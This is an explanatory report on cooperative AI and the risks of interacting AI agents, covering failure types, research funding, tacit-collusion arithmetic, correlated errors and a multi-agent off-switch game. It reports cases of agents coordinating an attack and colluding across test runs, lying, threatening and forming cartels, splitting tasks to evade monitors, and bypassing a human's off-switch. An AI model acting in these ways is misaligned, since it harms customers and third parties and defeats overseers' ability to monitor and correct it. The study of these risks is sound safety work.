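# Cooperative AI and the risks of firms and economies made of interacting AI agents

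## What cooperative AI studies and how agents come to interact

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems can find and keep to arrangements that benefit everyone affected. The field covers groups of machines, or of machines and people, in which each member's actions change the result for the others. Researchers study how such groups reach agreement and why they often fail. They also study cases where agreement among machines is harmful, as when two pricing programs settle on a high price and their customers pay it. The name came into use around 2020, but the questions are older. They have become practical since companies began to deploy AI systems that act on their behalf, often several at a time.

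### Agents and the ways they meet

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan, acts through software tools, observes the results and repeats these steps until its task is done. For example, an agent with access to a calendar and an email account can arrange a meeting by writing to the guests, reading their replies and proposing other times until everyone has accepted. The same model is not an agent when it is used as a chatbot that answers one question and stops. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report with 44 authors from universities, AI companies and nonprofits, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that it is not always clear what counts. They use "principal" for the person or organisation that an agent acts for. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect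 one another.

A multi-agent system often begins with one agent that has too much to do. This agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among subagents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this arrangement in the documentation for its programming tool, Claude Code. Each subagent works in its own context window (the text that a model can take into account at once) and returns a result to the agent that called it. The orchestrator therefore works from that result rather than from everything the subagent read and tried. Subagents that the orchestrator has named can also message one another, so the hierarchy is not strict.

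Agents can also work as peers. In an agent team, several agents share a task that one principal has set, send each other messages directly and keep a common task list. They can interfere with each other's work. Anthropic warns that Claude Code does not give teammates separate working copies of a project, and advises users to divide the work so that each teammate works on a different set of files. A swarm is looser, with many agents working in parallel without a fixed hierarchy.

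The remaining case is a market, where agents with different principals interact without a prior relationship or an assigned common task. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may both gain from a sale, but a lower price benefits the buyer at the seller's expense. An agent economy is a market or set of markets in which such agents trade, bargain and compete.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a private classified marketplace for one week in which its employees' Claude agents bought and sold the employees' belongings. NDTV reports that 69 people at the San Francisco office took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude first asked each participant what they would sell, what they hoped to buy and how their agent should negotiate, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed sales in ordinary language. According to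 Anthropic's *Project Deal*, they struck 186 deals, and the owners met afterwards to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Conditions were easier than in most markets because the traders were colleagues, the sums were small, and Claude models acted on both sides of each deal.

An agent-run firm is a business in which one or more agents make the daily decisions, while people serve as owners, supervisors or hired workers. A shop is agent-run if an agent decides what to stock and what to charge, even if a person fills the shelves. PYMNTS, a news site on payments and commerce, describes an everyday case in Project Vend, an earlier Anthropic trial in which a Claude agent ran a small vending operation in an office. An agent-run firm may have a single agent in charge or a team led by an orchestrator, and it becomes part of an agent economy once its suppliers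 or customers also use agents.

### How many agents are in use

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft (2026) wrote that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for tracking them, since its launch in May. This count of registry entries indicates scale but little more, because some registered agents may sit idle and other agents run on employees' own machines without the IT department's knowledge. Microsoft announced new tools for finding those unknown agents on the same day.

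*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Far fewer companies run agents in coordinated groups. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June 2026, and only 15% had reached scaled, orchestrated multi-agent deployments (News Anyway, *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). Another 42% were still testing small numbers of agents, and 43% were extending them to more departments. Seven in ten named an inability to trust and govern agents as a barrier.

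All three companies sell agents or advice about them, and the surveys rely on executives' reports about their own firms. None of the figures measures how often agents acting for different principals interact, which is the number that people worried about agent economies would need most.

### Where the field came from

Computer scientists studied groups of interacting programs long before today's AI models existed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) traces the work from distributed AI to the field of multi-agent systems. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers mostly simulated groups, using game theory and models of complex systems. In the 1990s and early 2000s, they turned to building systems for problems that involve many parties, such as auctions, negotiation and disaster response. Later, researchers worked on agents that learn to communicate and collaborate.

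The most famous successes, however, came from contests such as backgammon, chess, go, poker and StarCraft. In a two-player contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Dafoe and colleagues thought this emphasis was misplaced. If two players have two options each, and each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have at least some interest in common. The researchers also used keywords to sort citations to work on multi-agent problems. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward), 10 to 15% of these citations were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. They acknowledge that sorting by keyword is imprecise, but the gap is wide.

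They proposed a field with a narrower aim, helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and named four abilities this requires. Their running example is traffic. A self-driving car needs to understand that the driver beside it is trying to cross several lanes in a hurry. It needs to communicate, for instance to warn the cars behind it of debris on the road. It needs commitment, because another car may make room only if the first can credibly promise to keep moving and not stay in the gap. Populations of drivers also need institutions, such as a congestion charge. The researchers also warned that the same skills can be used to exclude or coerce others.

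Cooperative AI overlaps with research on alignment, which studies how far a system's behaviour matches what its principals and society want of it. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a machine and the human whose wishes take priority. They describe cooperative AI as dealing mainly with "horizontal" problems, among several principals whose wishes all count, and as taking those wishes as given. Even if the vertical problem were solved for every agent in a market, the agents would still have to bargain with each other.

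Within months, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its founders announced the charity in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. The Foundation gives grants, supports doctoral students and runs seminars. Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, has since joined its board. In February 2025 the Foundation published the report by Hammond and colleagues, which classifies failures. Many of the later arguments in this area can be compared with that classification.

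### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the ways a multi-agent system can fail by whether the agents have the same goal or goals that only partly overlap, and by whether the people concerned want the agents to cooperate or compete.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Suppose one agent writes a data file that another must read, and each picks a format, CSV or JSON, without consulting the other. If the formats match, the job succeeds and both score 1. If they differ, both score 0. Agents that choose at random will match half the time, for an average score of 0.5. If one agent first tells the other which format it will use, both can score 1, because neither gains by misleading the other. This works only if the agents have the same goal. Two agents competing for a prize that only one can win do not share a goal in this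 sense, even though each wants to win.

Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to remove much of this trouble, except where decisions take a split second or messages cost too much. To illustrate the remaining problem, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American rule of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Because the researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, the failure rate doesn't indicate how often real conventions conflict. The test does show that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a sound rule.

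Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that all of them would prefer. The standard game theory model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two agents, A and B, might have different principals but rely on the same web service, which slows down under heavy load. Each can limit its requests (cooperate) or flood the service (defect). In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

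| | B cooperates | B defects |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting either way, and so does B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual defection is the only such outcome here. The outcome of 5 and 0 looks unfair, but it doesn't count as conflict under this definition because any change that helps the loser hurts the winner.

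Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person should cooperate with an imaginary twin, and AI developers can create a real version of this case by running two agents on the same model. Some decision theorists hold that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate even in a single round, because the copy will probably make the same choice, so the only likely results are 3 each and 1 each. Others reply that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting still gives it a higher payoff whatever the copy does.

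Collusion is cooperation between agents that are meant to compete or work independently. In a simple example, two sellers have a product that costs them 10 a unit, and 100 buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the buyers split evenly. When both sellers charge 15, each sells 50 units and earns 250. If one cuts its price to 14, it gets all the buyers and earns 400, while the other earns nothing. If both charge 14, each earns 200. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the price high is the cooperative move. Competition should drive the price down towards 10. If both sellers cooperate and stay at 15, the buyers pay 500 more in total than they would at 10.

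Collusion is explicit if sellers agree on a price and tacit if they keep prices high without an agreement, for example because each has learned that the other matches every cut. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will apply well to AI agents, which may pass information in ways unlike human conversation. Collusion can also happen outside markets. Several proposals for keeping AI systems safe have one system check another, which does not work if the checker lets the other's errors through.

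The same report lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, where one agent knows something another does not; network effects, where a small change in the links between agents shifts the behaviour of the whole group; selection pressures that favour bad behaviour; destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other; difficulties of commitment and trust; emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that no member has alone; and multi-agent security, meaning new openings for attack. The report places correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake because they share a model, instructions or information, under network effects. The factors overlap, and the report does not claim that the list is complete.

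The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its announcement of the study, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. By November 2026 it was describing recent safety incidents as notably multi-agent. Its examples included an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an espionage campaign involving Claude.

### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how much these failures matter.

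- Counts of papers, grants and researchers show where effort goes. Whether an area deserves more is a separate judgement.
- Theory can prove that a bad outcome is possible even when every agent does what its principal asks, given certain assumptions about the agents and their choices.
- Controlled experiments let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the model or its instructions, and see what difference it makes in a simplified setting.
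- Trials of real businesses test agents against customers, suppliers and actual money, though often with one shop and no comparison.
- Observation and incident reports establish that something has happened in real use. They miss failures that nobody noticed or chose to publish.
- Expert rankings record what informed people think most worth working on, and depend heavily on who was asked.

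## How much research effort the area receives

People who study interacting AI agents tend to think the area gets too little attention. Hammond and colleagues call the risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and give two reasons. When they wrote, in early 2025, groups of advanced agents were still rare, and some of those in use worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. Researchers also had many unsolved problems with single agents, and groups are harder to study. They also criticize developers for building and testing models in isolation even though the models will soon have to interact.

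Other critics argue that AI safety still treats groups of agents as a side issue because much of its early writing pictured one very powerful system escaping human control. They point to July 2026, when OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face during a security test and commentators mostly asked what it implied about takeover by a single model. Researchers in cooperative AI had already described harmful coordination and suggested remedies, such as monitoring for collusion and giving agents a way to report misbehaviour. Some advocates want to simulate populations of agents as large as a small society and change one factor at a time, such as how credible the agents' promises are, to learn which kinds of deployment go badly.

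Counts of papers, staff, money and tests can show how small the research effort is, but much of the disagreement is about how large it should be, which can't be determined from those counts.

### Papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, published by the leading developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found the papers by searching the companies' websites and a large archive of preprints. They assigned each paper to whichever of 11 research approaches fitted it best. Better use of human feedback in training accounted for 31 papers, and 19 dealt with interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal workings into concepts that people can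 understand. None was assigned to multi-agent safety.

The count of zero exaggerates the gap, as Delaney and colleagues explain. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and its staff had helped build Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation in groups of agents. Work like this fell outside the count because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website did not link to the paper, or the title lacked the search terms. Senior figures at two of the companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, also sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

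Delaney and colleagues also had to correct an early version of their study because faulty code had left out relevant papers. Even after the correction, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reported in a comment on a forum post about the study (Stein-Perlman, 2024, in *IAPS*) that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability papers. If the search had an even chance of finding any given paper, it would have missed all of four multi-agent papers only one time in 16. However, the misses were not random, and a search by title would tend to overlook researchers who didn't describe their multi-agent work as safety research.

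The count of zero papers also doesn't predict whether the companies will work on the area later. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. A year later, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) listed all three companies among those working on control.

A broader count includes universities as well as companies. It covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model read their titles and abstracts, classified 2,328 as safety research and gave each of those a main topic. Multi-agent safety was the main topic of 45 safety papers, or about 2%, compared with 657 for interpretability. Over the same period, safety research grew from 0.3% to 8.3% of accepted papers.

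Multi-agent safety has a small share of the papers, at two per cent, but it ranks ninth among the 17 topics because a few topics account for most of the papers. Scheming and deception had 34 papers, control had 9 and research on biological risk had 3. If multi-agent safety is neglected by this measure, several other topics probably are too. The count also depends on where the model drew the boundaries between topics. A paper about two models that collude to fool a monitor could reasonably go under monitoring, control or multi-agent safety. The count covers only some conferences, so it leaves out technical reports, such as the one by Hammond and colleagues, and papers from the specialist conferences where researchers on multi-agent systems have long published.

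### Staff and money

Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated how many people work on each line of technical safety research, in full-time equivalents. Its estimate was 10 for theory for aligning multiple AIs, which uses game theory to predict how groups of agents will behave, and 10 to 15 for tools for testing and auditing such groups. It estimated 100 to 200 for reverse engineering, a branch of interpretability, which is four to ten times as many as the two multi-agent lines combined.

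These are rough guesses. The reviewers say they are specialists in almost none of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry, using only public information. Seven of the nine people they name under tools also appear under theory, so some people's time may count twice. However, Arb Research has a wider heading, "Multi-agent first", with four more lines of work and a combined total of 40 to 65 staff. Most of the extra work is about whose values an AI system should follow, or how to base those values on human institutions. That work matters to a society with many agents, but researchers could do it without studying how agents interact.

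The table lists these estimates beside the two paper counts, but the categories match only loosely. For example, Delaney and colleagues counted all safety evaluations, while Arb Research's figure is for tests of what models can do.

| Topic | Company papers, Jan 2022 to July 2024 | Estimated full-time staff, 2025 | Conference papers, 2019 to mid-2026 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Alignment through training and feedback | 31 | over 500 | 457 |
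| Interpretability | 19 | 100–200 (reverse engineering only) | 657 |
| Tests of capabilities and safety | 9 | over 100 | 55 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 20–25 | 45 |

Multi-agent safety ranks last in each column, though it is close behind testing in the conference papers. The table omits some even smaller lines of work. Arb Research counted three people on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme for describing aligned agents, and between one and five on efforts to copy the brain's social instincts.

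Funding is harder to measure than staffing. The $15 million committed to the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021 was a founding pledge, so it doesn't show how much the Foundation spends each year. Arb Research names other funders but gives no sums. They include Google DeepMind, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In June 2026 the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences took up the subject under the title *Scaling AI safety for a multi-agent world*.

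The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on new technologies, funds work on multi-agent safety. It wants prototypes that help people and AI systems negotiate, keep agreements and detect deception. Past projects include tests of whether agents can collude through hidden messages while another system supervises them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, itself a funder, is also on the list, so adding up every funder's budget could count the same money twice. The total could also include work that isn't specific to multi-agent systems. One Foresight project, for example, studies an agent that is part of its own environment, a problem that can arise with no second agent present.

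The two surveys mention little government funding for multi-agent safety. Arb Research names no government funder under theory or tools for multiple AIs, although it names British and Canadian safety institutes under unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect both multi-agent safety and safety by design, which tries to build systems with formal guarantees of good behaviour. But the British government's research agency ARIA had already committed £59 million to safety by design, and neither survey mentions a public programme of similar size for multi-agent safety.

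### Tests in model reports

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaves in safety tests. The card could also cover what happens when copies of the model work together or meet a rival's model, but few do. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) found only two examples. One is the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which has some basic tests of what several agents can do together. The other is Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses in a simulation.

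Anderson's count dates from 26 August 2026, and he is research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in showing that such tests are lacking. Companies may run tests that they don't publish. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for holding safety research back, including the risk of helping competitors and the effort of writing a paper. Still, outsiders can't check private tests, so the published ones matter most to them.

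Anderson accepts that testing a single agent could in theory bring out the same bad behaviour it would show in a group, but he argues that such a test can't reveal how a group will develop over time or what it can do jointly. He sees a similar gap in monitoring because, as far as he knows, every system in use examines one agent's record at a time. An attacker can get past this by splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking parts and giving each part to a different agent.

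Companies' advice to outside researchers also gives a clue to their priorities. Anthropic's 2025 list, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, puts governance for groups of agents last, under "Miscellaneous", next to unlearning. The list is not a ranking, and Anthropic calls both subjects promising areas that don't fit its other headings, which cover such things as evaluating a model, understanding its reasoning and overseeing its work. In the entry on groups of agents, Anthropic says it expects very powerful AI to arrive as many interacting instances, and warns that these could fail together even if each were aligned with human values. Even so, the company appears to organise most of its research around individual models.

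### Capability work and safety work

Companies put a lot of effort into making agents work together. They sell products in which an orchestrator directs subagents, and they will lose customers if those agents drop messages or overwrite each other's files. Delaney and colleagues expected this commercial value to draw companies towards multi-agent research, but they expected two other incentives to push the opposite way. When a single system fails, it is clear which company made it, but a failure that arises between several companies' systems may have no obvious culprit. For the same reason, regulators would struggle to write rules that assign responsibility.

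Developers have different incentives to fix the three kinds of failure described in the previous section. Miscoordination hurts the principal who set the task, who is usually a paying customer, so developers have a strong reason to fix it. When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are in conflict, each developer can please its own customer by making its agent a tougher bargainer, even if both customers would do better with agents that settled quickly. When agents collude on prices, their principals may profit at the buyers' expense. Commercial effort is therefore likely to go mostly to miscoordination, and it would be a mistake to count that effort as progress on conflict or collusion.

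Developers would also find it awkward to study the neglected part together, because testing how one company's agents behave with another's requires rivals to share access and possibly trade secrets. Delaney and colleagues point out that such cooperation might raise antitrust concerns. They add that companies can legally work together on matters such as technical standards, and that several developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. However, no single company has a strong reason to be the first to propose joint tests.

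Capability work can also create new hazards. Developers train models to serve as subagents, which teaches them to take instructions from other agents. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training helped make its agents defer to one another in the July incident. Training models to resist exploitation can cause the opposite problem. Anthropic had trained Claude to resist hostile agents, and it named that training as one cause of Claude's lies, threats and cartels in Vending Bench Arena. Anderson concludes that developers must balance several kinds of failure, because an agent that is hard to exploit may also be needlessly aggressive.

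Spending on agent teams is a poor measure of spending on safety. Training subagents to share information efficiently improves a company's product, but the same training may make their messages harder for people to read. Such work counts towards safety when somebody also checks for effects of this kind, including effects on people outside the team.

### What changed in 2026

The first reason Hammond and colleagues give for the neglect of this area is that systems of interacting AI agents are rare. That reason has weakened now that companies register millions of agents, but few companies run them in coordinated groups yet.

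Companies and governments have also begun to report on interactions between agents. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be separate. At the Black Hat security conference the next day, OpenAI researchers described coordination among their agents. Anthropic also published experiments in which agents with conflicting goals shared one software project. These organisations had access to the relevant models and records, which academic researchers often lack.

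The July incident also weakens part of the argument about blame. Every agent in the attack belonged to OpenAI, so nobody had to work out which company was responsible. Swarms run by one developer now carry an obvious risk to that developer's reputation, which should lead to more research on them. The argument still applies to markets where agents from several developers interact, because a bad result there may have many small causes and each company can blame the others.

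None of this shows that staff numbers have caught up. The Arb Research estimates are from 2025, and a year of incidents and announcements can come well before any growth in the number of trained researchers. Anderson wrote that the Foundation wanted to hire experienced researchers and mentor junior ones, so it thought it had too few.

### Arguments against the claim of neglect

One objection is that a count of papers labelled as AI safety misses nearly all of the older research on multi-agent systems. Hammond and colleagues rely heavily on that research, and they recommend borrowing from older efforts to regulate financial markets, where automated traders already affect one another. This is a strong objection to any claim that the theory is missing.

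Older theory is weaker on how today's agents will behave. Delaney and colleagues name two features that human parties lack. AI systems can be exact copies of one another, and they might show each other their code, which could make a promise far easier to believe. Older theory may help analyse such cases, but researchers still need experiments to find out what a particular model will do.

Some researchers think it makes more sense to align single agents first, because an agent that ignores its own principal is unlikely to respect a bargain with a stranger, and honest, transparent agents would make cooperation easier. Many advocates of multi-agent work, including Hammond and colleagues, accept much of this argument.

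One reply is that alignment leaves the bargaining between principals unsolved. A more practical reply is that several plans for making a single system safe already use more than one model. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. In some control schemes, a trusted but weaker model inspects the work of a stronger one. Collusion would defeat such plans, so research on collusion can't be postponed until single agents are safe. Research on fair bargaining between obedient agents might be postponed longer.

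Another objection is that relations among rival agents would hardly matter if one system quickly became far more capable than all the others combined. Dropping the subject on these grounds would require near-certainty of that outcome, which few people can justify. Even if one system did come to dominate, many agents would compete beforehand, and what happened then could influence which system won and what it was like.

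Besides, a dominant system would probably not be a single agent. Hammond and colleagues observe that training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is easy, so a developer can spread the cost over millions of instances. If one developer controlled all the instances, conflict between principals would matter less, but correlated failure would matter more because every copy would share the model's flaws.

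Capable agents might solve these problems themselves by negotiating better than people do and inventing ways to enforce their agreements. But players in the prisoner's dilemma defect even when they understand the game perfectly, so more intelligence helps only if it also gives agents a way to commit, such as a contract or the ability to inspect each other. Advocates of early research want people to help design these tools before large numbers of agents settle into habits without them.

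The hardest objection to answer is that the area may be small because progress is difficult. A simulated society is expensive to run, its results may depend on small details, and nobody knows how well a short experiment predicts years of real trade. More realistic experiments are also more dangerous, since agents with internet access can do real damage. Delaney and colleagues warn funders against relying only on gaps in company research and say they should also ask how promising an approach is, whether it could cause harm and which institutions are well placed to pursue it.

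## Why well-behaved agents can produce a bad result together

Simulating a large society of agents is expensive, but simple arithmetic can show how a group fails even when nothing is wrong with any of its members. A spectator who stands up sees the match better, but if everyone stands, nobody does. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies this idea to software agents. It points out that well-behaved parts can make up a badly behaved system, and badly behaved parts a well-behaved one, so people have to judge the system as a whole by its purpose.

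As Anderson notes, a group may also lack a safety property that every member has. One such property is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

### How prices can stay high without an agreement

The two sellers from the first section pay 10 a unit for their product and both charge their 100 buyers 15. In a single round, either can gain by undercutting the other. But if they compete every day, a seller that undercuts may start a price war and lose later profits.

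Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work out when this threat is enough. Suppose n sellers have the same costs and share a total profit of π in each round. All of them keep the price high until somebody undercuts, and from then on they compete and earn nothing. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that keeps its price high earns π/n in every round, which is worth

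π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts by a cent attracts every buyer, earns almost π once and gets nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good when 1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If δ is 0.6, two sellers who keep their price at 15 each earn 250 a round, worth 625 in total. Undercutting brings in about 500, so the high price lasts. With three sellers, each earns about 167 a round, worth 417, so undercutting is more profitable and the price falls to cost. The more sellers there are, the less each has to lose from a price war and the more it can take from the others.

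If sellers discount the future only because money now can earn interest, the condition for collusion to hold becomes an interest rate of at most 1/(n − 1) per round.

| Sellers | Lowest δ at which collusion holds | Highest interest rate per round |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.875 | 14% |

These rates are per round, and software can make rounds very short. At a yearly interest rate of 10%, sellers that change prices once a day face a rate of about 0.03% per round, and by the formula about 3,800 of them could collude. That many are unlikely to manage it, because the formula assumes that every seller notices each price cut at once, that costs are equal, that no new competitor enters and that the sellers have somehow settled on the same high price. Ivaldi and colleagues expect settling on a price to become harder as the number of sellers grows. Still, the calculation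 suggests that impatience will rarely stop fast pricing agents from colluding. They would still have to notice price cuts and settle on a price, and software that watches competitors all day is likely to be good at noticing price cuts.

Uncertainty about the future makes collusion harder. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) adds a probability α that the market disappears after each round, which raises the minimum discount factor needed for collusion to (1 − 1/n)/(1 − α). Eight sellers could not collude at any discount factor if the market had more than a 12.5% chance of ending each round. *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002) shows that when interest rates change, collusive prices depend on how much the discount factor varies as well as on its level.

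In this account, each seller earns as much as it can for its principal, at the buyers' expense, without having to break a rule or send a message. But meeting the condition only means that collusion can last. Charging the competitive price is also stable at every value of δ, and Ivaldi and colleagues say that theory does not predict which outcome an industry will reach. Only experiments with pricing agents can show what a particular model does.

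### Why a known last round matters

The argument above assumes that the sellers always have future profits to lose. Suppose instead that two sellers know the market will close after ten rounds. In round ten they have no future profits to protect, so both undercut. In round nine, each knows the other will undercut in round ten whatever it does, so keeping its price high earns it nothing later, and both undercut then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and it would apply equally to a market with a thousand rounds.

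This unravelling requires each seller to be sure that the others will follow the reasoning all the way back. A little doubt can make it worthwhile to keep the price high for a while and see how the others respond. An agent's last round may also not be its company's last. A company may retire a pricing agent after a month but go on selling the same product with a new one, and a price war would still hurt the company. An agent that cares about its principal's profits therefore has a reason to avoid a price war even when its own work is about to end.

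### Errors that accumulate and errors that coincide

A team whose members all want the same thing can still fail because small errors add up. Suppose a job has twenty steps, an agent completes each one correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job. The chance that the whole job goes right is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, the agents would need to be about 99.7% reliable at each step.

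If a second agent checks the work and fixes four out of five mistakes, the reliability of each step rises to 99% and the reliability of the whole job to about 82%. This assumes that the checker is equally good at catching mistakes whoever makes them. But a checker that runs on the same model as the worker may overlook the mistakes that the worker tends to make.

The same problem affects agents that never work together. Suppose 100 shops each have their own purchasing agent, and each agent places a bad order on 5% of days. If the agents err independently, about five shops place a bad order on a typical day. If the agents share a model and always make the same mistakes, all 100 shops place a bad order on 5% of days and none do on the rest.

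| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Average number of agents wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none is wrong | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that ten or more are wrong | about 3% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | practically zero | 5% |

Testing a single agent gives the same error rate whether the agents' errors are independent or identical, so a supplier can't learn from the test which kind it faces. A supplier can absorb five bad orders on an ordinary day but might not survive a hundred at once. Asking many agents the same question and taking the majority answer almost always corrects independent errors, but it does nothing for identical ones. Real agents' errors are partly shared, because copies of one model have the same flaws but see different information and vary randomly in their outputs. Even a small shared part is serious. If each of 100 agents fails on 5% of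 days and a common flaw causes a tenth of those failures, all 100 will fail together about one day in 200.

Anderson describes two ways agents' misbehaviour could become correlated even if their model is not generally misaligned. A harmful idea can spread from agent to agent through messages, or many agents can meet the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository or a popular website. He considers such failures less dangerous than a coordinated plot but thinks developers underestimate them. He advises monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. This makes shared blind spots less likely, though models trained on similar data may still have some.

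### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows that a single agent that is unsure what a person wants can have a reason to let the person decide whether it acts. In the version that later researchers use, the agent can act at once, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose the agent thinks its action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because a person who knows the true value will approve the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad.

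In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether this holds for groups. They first model a person who knows what an action is worth but sometimes makes the wrong choice, more often when the stakes are small. A parameter β measures how error-prone the person is. If the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent prefers to wait when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), or between −0.5 and 0.5 when σ and β both equal 1. Outside this range, the agent expects the person's mistakes to do more harm than the person's knowledge does good, so it acts or switches itself off without asking.

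In the main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a single marketing manager can stop either campaign. An agent can launch its campaign without letting the manager stop it, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, and the firm's profit is the average of what each would have earned alone, weighted by those shares. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the profit each agent expects for the firm, with agent 1's estimate first.

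| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. Agent 2 likewise waits if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so each agent is corrigible on its own. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects slightly more from launching (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also prefers to launch (0.10 against 0.03), and agent 1 then has no reason to go back to waiting (−0.10 against −0.18). The only pair of definite choices in which neither agent can do better by changing its own is for both to launch, ignoring the manager. Both then expect a worse result than if they had both waited.

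Both agents want the firm to profit and differ only in what they believe about the campaigns. An agent that launches first prevents the manager from running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

Agrawal and colleagues trace the failure to how much an agent's own action changes the outcome once the other has acted. If agent 2 has launched, a launch by agent 1 moves 40% of the budget from a campaign it expects to lose 0.48 to one it expects to earn 0.48, a gain of 0.38. Because only part of the budget moves, agent 1 is also less uncertain about the effect, and the expected gain below which it would wait falls from 0.5 to 0.16. The gain of 0.38 is well above that, so agent 1 launches too.

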